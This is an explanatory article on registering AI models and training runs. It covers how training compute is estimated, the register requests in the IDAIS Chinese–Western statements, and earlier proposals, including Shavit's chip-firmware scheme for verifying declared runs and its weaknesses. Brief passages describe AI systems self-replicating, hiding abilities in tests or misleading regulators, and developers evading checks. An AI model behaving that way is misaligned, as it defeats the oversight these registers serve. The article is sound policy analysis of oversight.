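# Registering AI training runs: what Chinese–Western scientist statements proposed and what governments adopted

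## What is a register of AI models, and how is training compute counted?

A register of AI models is a list of powerful AI systems that a public authority keeps, with some facts about each system and the company that built it. Governments already keep such lists for medicines, chemicals and companies, but the idea is newer for AI. Since October 2023, scientists from China and Western countries have signed joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI. In several of these they ask governments to register powerful models, and in one they ask governments to register training runs. The United States, the European Union and China have each written rules that require some developers to tell public authorities about their models. China began writing such rules in 2021.

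A training run is the computation in which a developer fits a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to a large amount of data. It takes place before anyone uses the model and can last months for a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A government that first learns of a frontier model at its release may therefore learn of it months after training began.

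### Why a government would want to know

The basic argument for a register is that a government cannot inspect or restrict a model it does not know exists. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) opens its case for national registers with a comparison to company law. A company that registers must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, and a lawsuit or public prosecution begins with the delivery of those papers. Similarly, if models were registered and a legislature later required safety tests or stronger security, officials would already know which models the law covered and whom to contact.

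Until recently, states had no warning that a company was training a powerful model until the company announced it, according to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025). With notice before the run, outside testers could have staff ready when training ends, and security agencies could help protect the computers from theft or sabotage. Belfield adds that governments want assurance that nobody is conducting a secret or unsafe run on their territory. A register gives only part of that assurance, because it lists only the developers who come forward. To find the others, a government needs its own evidence, such as satellite data, which Belfield notes can often show what powers a large computing cluster.

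Registers also have drawbacks, and McKernon and colleagues name three: a leak could expose trade secrets or hazardous training techniques, the paperwork could burden both developers and officials, and developers have reasons not to register unless failing to do so carries a penalty. Belfield answers the paperwork concern well by arguing that a company planning such an expensive computation already knows when, where and on what hardware it will run. His reply is weaker for the finished model's expected abilities, because developers do forecast them but Belfield himself acknowledges that training can bring surprises.

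### Kinds of duty

Several legal duties would give an authority information about a model. They differ in what the authority may do with that information and, most importantly, in whether it can refuse permission.

| Duty | What the developer does | Can the authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enters a model, a training run or itself in an official list | Not by virtue of the list alone |
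| Notification | Tells the European Commission that a model meets the EU's condition for "systemic risk" | No; the notice is not a request for permission |
| Reporting | Sends specified information about training, security or tests, once or at intervals | No |
| Filing (*bei'an*) | Submits information about an algorithm or generative AI service to China's cyberspace regulator | In form it is a record, but the regulator can withhold acceptance |
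| Licensing | Applies for permission before acting | Yes, and it can withdraw the permission later |

Licensing differs from the other four. As McKernon and colleagues define it, a licence determines who may carry out an activity at all, and it takes effect before a product reaches the market. They deliberately leave licensing out of their proposed register because they think the tests and standards that a licensing office would apply to AI are still immature, so the office would grant or refuse permission on poor grounds.

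Even so, a register can put strong pressure on developers without any power to refuse a model. The same proposal would fine developers a percentage of annual turnover for non-compliance and require businesses to check that any frontier model they use is registered. A developer that skipped registration would then lose its business customers. Governments can also combine registration with authorisation. EU chemicals law requires suppliers to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, but requires special authorisation only for substances of high concern.

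The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, and must also take steps to make the model safe and secure. Both duties also apply to open-source models. The notice identifies which providers owe the further duties, and any power to intervene comes from other parts of the law. Chinese filing is harder to classify. The rules describe it as submitting information, but a service may be unable to launch without the regulator's acceptance.

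Names are therefore a poor guide to what a scheme does. Five questions are a better one:

1. What triggers the duty? It may be an amount of training compute (a compute threshold), a level of tested or expected ability (a capability threshold), or the use to which someone puts the system.
2. Who bears it: the developer of the model, the company that offers it to the public, or the owner of the computers?
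3. When does it fall due: before training, during it, before release, or afterwards?
4. What must the responsible party disclose?
5. What can the authority then do?

Under the register McKernon and colleagues propose, a model would qualify by crossing a threshold for compute, size or training data. The threshold would be set just above the most capable models in existence when the register opened, with extra care for models built for dangerous fields such as biotechnology. The developer would register the model before public deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, training compute, training data, security and test results. The authority could fine developers that failed to register.

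Under the third answer, if a company has to register a model only before public deployment, it can train the model and use it internally for as long as it likes without telling anyone. Registering training runs instead of models allows earlier disclosure. Belfield's list of possible disclosures includes the expected start and end dates of training, the expected compute, and the location and security of the computing cluster, all of which the company could supply before the run begins.

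### Where the formula comes from

Both proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI development, calculates that if every person on Earth did one such operation a second, training a frontier model would take about 400 million years. That works out to roughly 10^26 operations.

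For the language models in use today a simple approximation gives the figure:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which is a word or part of a word. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Training processes each token in two passes. In the forward pass, the model produces a prediction. The computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works back from the error in the prediction to find how to adjust each parameter. This takes about four operations per parameter, because each layer requires two calculations of the same size as the one in the forward pass. One finds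 how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to continue the calculation in the layer before. The two passes together therefore take about six operations per parameter for each token.

The approximation leaves out some computation, mainly for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention requires more compute as the model takes in longer text at once. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect most of this compute because it stays small as long as the model's internal vectors are longer than about a twelfth of the text length in tokens. Large models easily meet this condition at ordinary text lengths, but training on very long documents pushes the true count above the formula's. Researchers also differ on which parameters to include in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling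 Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn words into numbers, while the later "Chinchilla" research counted all parameters.

### Three models

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows why the definition of N needs care. It is a mixture-of-experts model: its parameters fall into many groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so

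6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, an overstatement by a factor of eighteen. This mistake would move the model from well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to well above it. The usual convention is to count only active parameters. Epoch AI follows it in its database, and so does *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that tabulates the compute of open models.

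Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is simpler, since it is a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's own published figure is also 3.8 × 10^25. The match suggests the inputs are right, but it is only a limited test of the formula, because Meta may well have used the same one.

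Both sums cover pre-training, the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions. For DeepSeek-V3, these later stages took only about 4 percent of the chip time. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final runs. The usual figures for training compute exclude all of this additional work. A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify which of these operations count, and the European Commission (2025) covers the subject in an annex to its guidelines for general-purpose models.

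Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and nobody outside the company can calculate the model's training compute directly. Epoch AI estimates it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 13 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B and 150 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3, which would make Grok 4's training run the largest known. Unlike those two figures, this one is extrapolated from the previous model, Grok 3. Epoch AI started from what it knew of the resources used for Grok 3, assumed a degree of scaling up, and arrived at 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. It warns that the estimate rests largely on public statements from xAI "which are often vague".

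Outsiders have to estimate training compute because many developers publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of training data. If developers disclose their hardware, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed, and the fraction of that speed achieved in a real run, typically 30 to 50 percent. For example, OpenAI trained an image model for about 2,500 chip-days on chips capable of 125 trillion operations a second. Assuming 30 percent of top speed, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

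When a developer keeps even its hardware secret, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch AI reports that when it tried this method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An error of that size is tolerable in a chart of long-run trends, but it can change whether a model appears to fall under a law with a threshold of 10^25. The developer could resolve the uncertainty by disclosing how much compute it used.

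### Why regulators took to compute

Compute has two practical advantages. First, a developer can forecast it, because the company chooses N and D before it reserves the chips. A duty that depends on compute can therefore fall due before training starts, when there is not yet a model whose abilities could be tested. Second, measuring compute requires no access to the model's behaviour and no agreement about which behaviours are dangerous. An official can also check a declared figure against other facts. Belfield suggests comparing it with the length of the run, the size of the dataset and the predicted capability, and a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions.

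Counting compute is useful only if compute is related to what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues found evidence that it is. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell smoothly as compute rose. By their fitted curve, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 percent, provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Prediction error doesn't directly measure abilities such as helping with a cyberattack, and McKernon and colleagues treat compute only as a stand-in for capability. They would prefer to rely on capability tests, but in September 2024 they judged those tests inadequate for the purpose. The examples above show how rough a stand-in compute can be. V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet DeepSeek reported that it outperformed other open-source models.

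## What did the joint Chinese–Western statements ask governments to register?

Most of the joint requests for registration come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which scientists from China, Western countries and elsewhere discuss the most severe risks of AI and sign a common statement. These are Track II dialogues, meaning that participants may advise their governments but do not speak for them. IDAIS has met five times, near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. The signatories asked for registration in the first three statements but not in the London one. The published summaries of the Shanghai statement do not mention registration.

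### How the scientists write a statement

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues. It began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Local partners have included the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative in London.

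The participants write the statement at the meeting itself. In Beijing, they spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation and agreed on a text, which they presented to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. IDAIS, which organised the meeting, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this committed no government to anything. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the same order in Venice, where the scientists worked on the text in the first half of the meeting and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. One of these visitors, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed the statement.

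The scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and released the Oxford statement on 31 October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. IDAIS also gives 31 October as the date of the meeting, but *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, places the meeting earlier that month.

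Four of the 19 people on the organisers' list for Oxford held posts at Chinese institutions. The Beijing list has 24 names, and slightly more than half are from China. They include Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, and two people from companies that build large models: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, another Turing Award winner, also joined in Beijing. Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Some signatories worked for companies that would have had to register their models, although a personal signature does not bind an employer.

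The requests differ as follows.

| Statement | Object | Trigger | Recipient | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Creation, sale or use of models, including open-source copies and derivatives | An unspecified capability threshold | National governments | Registration is mandatory, but with no stated penalty |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Models and training runs | Unspecified compute or capability thresholds | National governments | Levers over distribution and operation; access to world markets only for countries whose rules pass an international audit |
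| Venice, September 2024 | Models | None stated for registration | National AI safety authorities, under an international body | The body ensures that states adopt registration; market access is a possible sanction for breaking global standards |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | No registration in the published summaries; safety evaluations and monitoring instead | "Advanced" models, in the organisers' summary | Not stated in the summaries | Mandatory safety evaluations; an international body for standards and verification |
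| London, April 2026 | No registration; testing before release instead | Cyber capability thresholds, which governments and developers would set together | Not stated for cyber testing | Delayed release under a "legal compact" |

### From models to training runs

The Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023) recommended mandatory registration for the "creation, sale or use" of models above a capability threshold, to give governments insight they lacked into emerging risks. The developer would register a model's creation, but a cloud company that offers the model to customers might have to register its sale, and the customers might have to register their use. Taken literally, the wording would require a hospital that used a sufficiently capable model to register that use, even if the developer had already registered the model. McKernon and colleagues later proposed a much narrower register, in which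 only the developer registers and businesses merely check that the model is on the list.

The Oxford signatories also wanted registration to cover "open-source copies and derivatives". A copy is the same set of parameters on someone else's computer. A derivative is usually a version that someone has trained further, for example on medical text. A popular open-weight model can have thousands of derivatives, and nobody has a complete list of the people who downloaded it. The signatories did not explain who would register each copy, or whether a derivative would still need to be registered if its abilities fell below the threshold.

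Another part of the same statement suggests why the signatories wanted copies on the register. They asked governments to define "red lines", behaviours that no AI system may show, and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, "including all copies". An authority would have to find the copies to shut them down, though the statement does not explicitly draw this connection. A register would help only with owners who had come forward. The signatories also asked governments to monitor large data centres, which could reveal some unregistered copies, but this would work better for finding those run by large commercial operators than a small model run privately.

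"Creation" could include training, but the Oxford duty is hard to apply at that stage because it depends on capability, which nobody can test before there is a model. Until then, a developer could only forecast whether the model would cross the threshold, and one that wanted to avoid the duty could make a low forecast.

IDAIS's Beijing statement, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), addresses this problem, intentionally or not, by calling for the immediate registration of "AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds". Developers can forecast compute, so a government could require them to register a run before it begins. However, the statement does not specify whether registration should happen before, during or after the run, and a rule that allowed it afterwards would lose much of the benefit.

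The reason for wanting to know about training is clearer in the Beijing statement than in the Oxford one, because the Beijing statement lists red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, increase its power unduly, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these abilities. Several of these could happen on the developer's premises before release, so a government that registered only models on sale would find out too late.

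The rule against misleading designers and regulators also gives a reason to use training compute as the trigger for registration. If a model can hide its abilities in tests, its developer may honestly report that it falls below a capability threshold when it does not. The model's behaviour in tests does not affect the number of operations used to train it. The Beijing signatories did not make this argument, but it follows from combining their red lines with their registration clause.

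The Beijing signatories dropped the Oxford registration clause's references to sale, use, copies and derivatives, along with the monitoring of data centres. The organisers' account gives no reason for the changes. The Beijing version is easier to administer because it concerns the people who train models rather than everyone who uses them. It is weaker on open-weight models, because a government could have a full record of the original training run and know nothing about the modified versions in circulation.

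IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), asked for "model registration" but not for the registration of training runs. It mentioned training runs later, in a passage on research into verification, meaning ways to check whether a claim about an AI system is true. Such methods might in future let states check each other's safety claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". It appears that one state would make the declaration and another would check it, as in arms control, whereas under the Beijing clause a company would give information to its own government.

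The two arrangements could work together, with a company registering a run with its government and the government declaring it to others. The Venice signatories treated such declarations as something that research might one day make verifiable, through outside audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips, but they did not ask states to start making them. They also did not define "significant". Of these texts, only the Beijing statement contains an outright request to register training runs.

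### Thresholds without numbers

The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts give no figure for training compute, and neither do the summaries of the Shanghai statement. The Beijing signatories asked for "certain" compute thresholds, and the Venice signatories gave no threshold for registration at all. The Venice text does describe "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line, but these determine how much testing and proof of safety a developer must provide, not whether it must register.

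Because the Beijing clause gives no compute threshold, governments could have claimed to follow it while covering different sets of models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25, but not DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered neither, but it would still have covered Grok 4 if Epoch AI's rough estimate of that model's compute is anywhere near correct.

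The word "or" in the Beijing clause is also ambiguous. It could mean that meeting either condition is enough to require registration, in which case DeepSeek-V3 might have had to register because of its capabilities, despite its modest compute. It could also mean that each government may choose which kind of threshold to use. A government that chose compute alone would then miss capable models trained with little compute, and one that chose capability alone would have the timing difficulty described above.

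In both Oxford and Beijing, the signatories did name a figure for safety spending. They asked developers and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety (in Oxford, they asked governments to fund outside research in "at least the same proportion"). But a spending share is easier to agree on at a two-day meeting than a compute threshold, because it needs no technical method of counting and does not become outdated as developers use more compute or learn to train better models with less. These are plausible reasons for leaving the compute threshold to regulators, though the statements do not give any.

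The statements also omit other details that a working register needs, such as what an entry should contain, how often a developer must update it, and the fine for failing to register. They are short declarations of principle, and it would be unfair to judge them as draft laws. But very different laws could satisfy a request for registration above an unspecified threshold, so a resemblance between one of these statements and a later law is weak evidence that the statement influenced it.

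### From visibility to control

The Oxford signatories proposed registration only to give governments visibility, and proposed stronger powers separately. Developers of frontier models would undergo independent audits of their safety and information security, and would send authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before deployment, that the system would not cross a red line. This condition comes close to licensing, because an unsatisfied regulator could presumably stop the developer from proceeding. It would apply whether or not the model was registered.

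The Beijing signatories went further, asking that registration give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" as well as a list. They did not specify the levers, which might include powers to remove a model from sale, order a company to switch it off, or cancel its registration. The clause mentions only distribution and operation, so it does not expressly let a government halt a training run it learns of through the register.

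For open-weight models, officials would need to use such a power before release, because once people have downloaded the parameters, an order to stop distribution works only on those who obey it. Early registration of a training run could give officials time to act, but only if the law let them delay the release. Registration would therefore be most useful combined with a power to delay release, which the Beijing text only partly describes.

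The Beijing signatories proposed putting pressure on governments as well as companies. Regulators in each country would adopt common requirements to prevent systems from crossing the red lines. An international auditor would check whether each country's rules met the standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. A developer in a country with inadequate rules could lose foreign customers even if it had behaved responsibly, which would give its government a reason to improve the rules. The plan would also require large economies to exclude one another's AI products if an auditor found their rules inadequate, and the signatories did not say who would appoint the auditor.

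The Venice statement proposed giving part of this work to an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities. The body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires" (agreed danger signs that call for a response). Developers would presumably still register with their own national authority, since the statement has the body check that states have adopted registration and does not describe a world register. Over time, the body could also set standards for verifying whether countries enforced their safety rules, with market access again as a possible reward or penalty.

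This changed the place of registration in the plan. The Beijing statement made it the first specific measure in the governance section and said governments should introduce it "immediately". In the Venice statement, it was one of several preparations for an emergency. Venice's most demanding proposal was that developers of highly capable models submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that a system is safe, before deployment. For the most capable models, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. A regulator with this power would rely less on a register to restrain developers, though it would still need to know that they existed.

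### The same request in *Science*

Several of the scientists also asked for registration in a joint paper outside IDAIS, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published on 20 May 2024. Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang and Xue were among the co-authors. An earlier version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, came out in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley Park meeting.

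The October 2023 version listed model registration among the things regulators should require, along with whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. The *Science* version was more precise, calling for the registration of key information on frontier AI systems and their datasets throughout the systems' life cycle. Registration throughout the life cycle would cover the training stage without making each training run a separate entry. None of the IDAIS registration clauses includes datasets, which would be among the more sensitive things for a company to disclose.

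Both versions of the paper keep registration separate from licensing. They say that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, which implies that a register would not be enough for the most dangerous cases. The paper's proposal to monitor supercomputers resembles the Oxford proposal on data centres. Because its authorship overlaps with that of the IDAIS statements, the paper is poor independent confirmation of the IDAIS requests. But it does show that the request for registration was more than a phrase inserted at one meeting, since prominent Chinese and Western scientists put their names to it repeatedly between October 2023 and September 2024.

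### The request drops out

The Shanghai meeting was mainly about deception, the possibility that AI systems mislead the people who build and supervise them. According to the organisers, the signatories made three requests. Developers should assure safety through rigorous evaluations, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after deployment. The international community should agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with a body to coordinate standards. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the same requests and says that much of the content echoes the earlier statements. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, is not an independent source, since its chief executive signed the statement.

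Neither account mentions a register or a compute threshold. But these are summaries, and they could easily have left out a phrase like the Venice reference to "model registration". They suggest that registration was no longer among the main requests in Shanghai, but don't establish that the signatories had removed it altogether.

The evidence from London is firmer because Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces the full statement in both Chinese and English. The statement contains no request to register models or training runs. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that all four conveners of the first dialogue signed it, so a change of leadership does not explain the omission.

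The London statement is about people outside governments using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. The signatories expected such people to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability at which a developer must test a model before release and, where necessary, delay its wide release. They wanted these rules "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". "Legal compact" could mean a treaty, a contract between a government and its companies, or something else. The official Chinese translation, *falü qiyue*, also suggests a legal contract but does not settle the meaning.

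Under this plan, a government could learn about a dangerous model without keeping a register if the developer had to share its test results with the government. The statement does not specify whether developers would have to do so for cyber capabilities. But for biology, the signatories proposed levels of oversight similar to those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with early access for the relevant authorities so that developers would not make the important judgements alone. In both fields, the duty would begin when there was a model to test, after training had started.

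The London statement also covered the users of models, as the Oxford clause had. Its signatories asked developers of models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities to control access, for example by verifying customers' identities, and to watch for misuse. The developer, not the government, would hold the record of who uses the model. This approach cannot work for open-weight models once people have downloaded them. The signatories said delays before release were particularly important for such models because release is irreversible.

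The London statement probably omits the request mainly because its subject had changed. The signatories were concerned with particular attacks that they thought were imminent, and a new register would do little by itself to protect a hospital's computers within a year. They may also have considered the request less necessary because some governments had already imposed duties to report or notify, though nothing in the text supports this. Nor does the text suggest that they had come to oppose registration. They described their list of cyber measures as "necessary but not sufficient" and as illustrative steps.

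About 400 researchers signed a letter in October 2026 that calls for a registry of security incidents, not of models. Chinese participation is unconfirmed, so the letter is not good evidence of what scientists on both sides agree on. An incident registry receives an entry after something has gone wrong, and it could record an accident involving a model that no authority had known about. The IDAIS signatories treated incident tracking and model registration as separate measures from the start. In Oxford they asked governments to do both, and in Venice they listed incident reporting alongside model registration.

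## Who had proposed registration before the first dialogue?

Well before the scientists met at Ditchley Park in October 2023, researchers in Britain and North America had proposed that governments register powerful models and that developers report large training runs. OpenAI's chief executive had told the US Senate that the most powerful models might need a licence. They all wanted governments to know more about who was building such models, but differed on whether officials should rely on public information, require companies to disclose more, or have the power to refuse permission.

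### Watching from outside

Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic made an early proposal that did not include a register. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they proposed that governments employ their own staff to measure what AI systems can do and track how this changes. They thought that facial recognition and deepfakes need not have surprised governments, since the research behind them had been under way for years.

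Most of the information would come from published papers, standard tests and products on the market. In 2019, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like this continuously instead of now and then.

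Whittlestone and Clark also suggested monitoring where developers use large amounts of compute. For language models, more compute means more potential for both benefit and harm, so knowing who was using the most would give officials early warning of which companies were likely to build highly capable systems. Officials could estimate the amounts from research papers. Whittlestone and Clark did not propose compulsory disclosure, and they said governments should generally seek no more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer has.

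Officials can rely on papers to learn how much compute companies use for training only as long as companies publish that information. OpenAI released no official figure for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, so a government would have had to guess or ask the company.

### Reporting large training runs

In 2022 the British government was reviewing the country's need for computing power, and several researchers used the consultation to raise the question of oversight. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), again including Clark, proposed in *Future of compute review* a tiered system in which the degree of government monitoring would depend on the amount of compute. In the same month, Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, discussed compute that the government might provide to researchers and proposed that people who wanted larger amounts meet further requirements, such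 as outside review of their systems.

The panel for the UK's Future of Compute Review reported in March 2023. It briefly acknowledged that AI systems trained with a lot of compute pose new risks, but made no recommendations about them. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called this a missed opportunity. They asked the government to explore requiring companies to report training runs above a "very high" threshold, and perhaps later to apply for a licence. The duty would apply to the training run itself, as in the registration clause of the Beijing statement a year later. They gave no figure for the threshold and suggested starting with a voluntary pilot among the companies most committed to responsible development.

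One of the five signatories, Girish Sastry, worked at OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already written in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". So at least one leading developer had publicly accepted the principle, although Altman's statement did not commit OpenAI to any specific action.

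The response to the British review did not specify whether a company should report before, during or after the run. In September 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recommended in *Keeping an eye on AI* that the government ask leading developers to inform it when they begin large training runs. Reporting would have been voluntary, but it would have given officials notice while the model was still in training.

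### Checking a declared run

A reporting duty depends on companies' honesty unless officials can check what they report. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, designed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind language model). He intended it both for governments overseeing companies on their own territory and for rival states checking one another's compliance with an agreement.

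Shavit compared the problem to nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can produce uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, so an inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know what its owner is doing with it. Shavit's solution has six steps.

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips suitable for efficient training in 2023, so governments could count the chips as they left the factory and track later sales.
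2. Firmware, the software built into a chip, interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's parameters that is in its memory. The moments have to be random, because a company that knew the schedule could swap in false parameters beforehand. The company stores the copy. The inspector's record contains only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy, which works like a fingerprint: different parameters would give a different code, but the code does not reveal the parameters.
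3. The company keeps a training transcript for each run. This consists of the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model at intervals. At first, the inspector receives only hashes of the transcript.
4. The inspector picks chips at random from the directory, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes. For each hash the company must produce a matching transcript.
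5. The inspector tests whether the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector chooses a few pairs of neighbouring copies of the model and repeats only the training between them. The result should come close to the second copy in each pair. An exact match is unlikely because of small variations in the hardware. Both sides trust the computers that carry out this test, and the computers have no outside connection, so the company's data stays secret.
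6. On the same computers, a program checks whether the run broke a rule, for instance by exceeding a compute limit, using forbidden data or producing a model that scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities.

The inspector does not need to examine every chip, because one chip with a stored hash is enough to expose a run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly carries out a run of about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. At full speed the run would occupy about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of the total. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one within 30 days is 95 percent. The probability q that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence of the run is therefore about 0.038 × 0.95, or 0.036. The probability that s chips all lack such evidence is (1 − q)^s. For a 90 percent chance of detection, this must fall to 0.1:

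s = log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.036) ≈ 63 chips a month.

A larger run occupies more chips, so the inspector can find it with fewer checks. Shavit gives these figures for a company with 100,000 chips:

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 |
| Hypothetical model | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 |
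| Larger hypothetical model | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 |

Shavit guarantees this detection rate only for runs at least twice the threshold. Evidence from the first half of such a run would not prove a violation, because the company could have stopped training at that point.

He also estimated that finding runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors. This assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Inspection would be much harder for smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have required about three times as many checks as a run of 10^25 FLOP.

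The weakest part of the design is the fifth step. Researchers had already found ways to fool the existing methods of checking a transcript, and Shavit left developing a reliable one to future work. Companies had also already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Many owners use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Inspectors had no straightforward way to tell this from AI training, so the scheme would have to exempt some chips. Shavit presented the scheme as a set of technical problems to solve before it could be used.

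One smaller part could still be useful for registration. A company could have its chips record a hash of the planned data and settings when training starts. The hash would later prove that the company had fixed its plan before it knew the result. An official could not read the plan from the hash alone, so a register would also need a written description of the run.

### Permission to train

Shavit's system could support a simple reporting duty, a requirement to get approval, or a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published on 12 April, favoured approval. It recommended that governments allow access to large amounts of specialised compute only after a comprehensive risk assessment. The institute, a campaign group, had called in March for a pause of at least six months in the largest AI experiments.

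To enforce this, governments would monitor compute use in data centres, and chip firmware would alert regulators to "unauthorized large training runs". The institute cited Shavit's paper for the firmware and the 2022 submission by Whittlestone and others for the monitoring. It also wanted independent auditors to certify powerful models before release, so developers would face one check before training and another before deployment.

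Since 2022 the United States had required a licence to export many advanced chips to certain countries, but the institute pointed out that this gave officials little information about large domestic training runs. Some Chinese companies had also avoided the restrictions by renting computers from cloud providers. The institute therefore asked cloud companies and major hardware suppliers to check who their customers were. It did not name a compute threshold. Instead, it endorsed an earlier plan by the economist Anton Korinek, under which a national AI agency would set the threshold and decide what companies must report.

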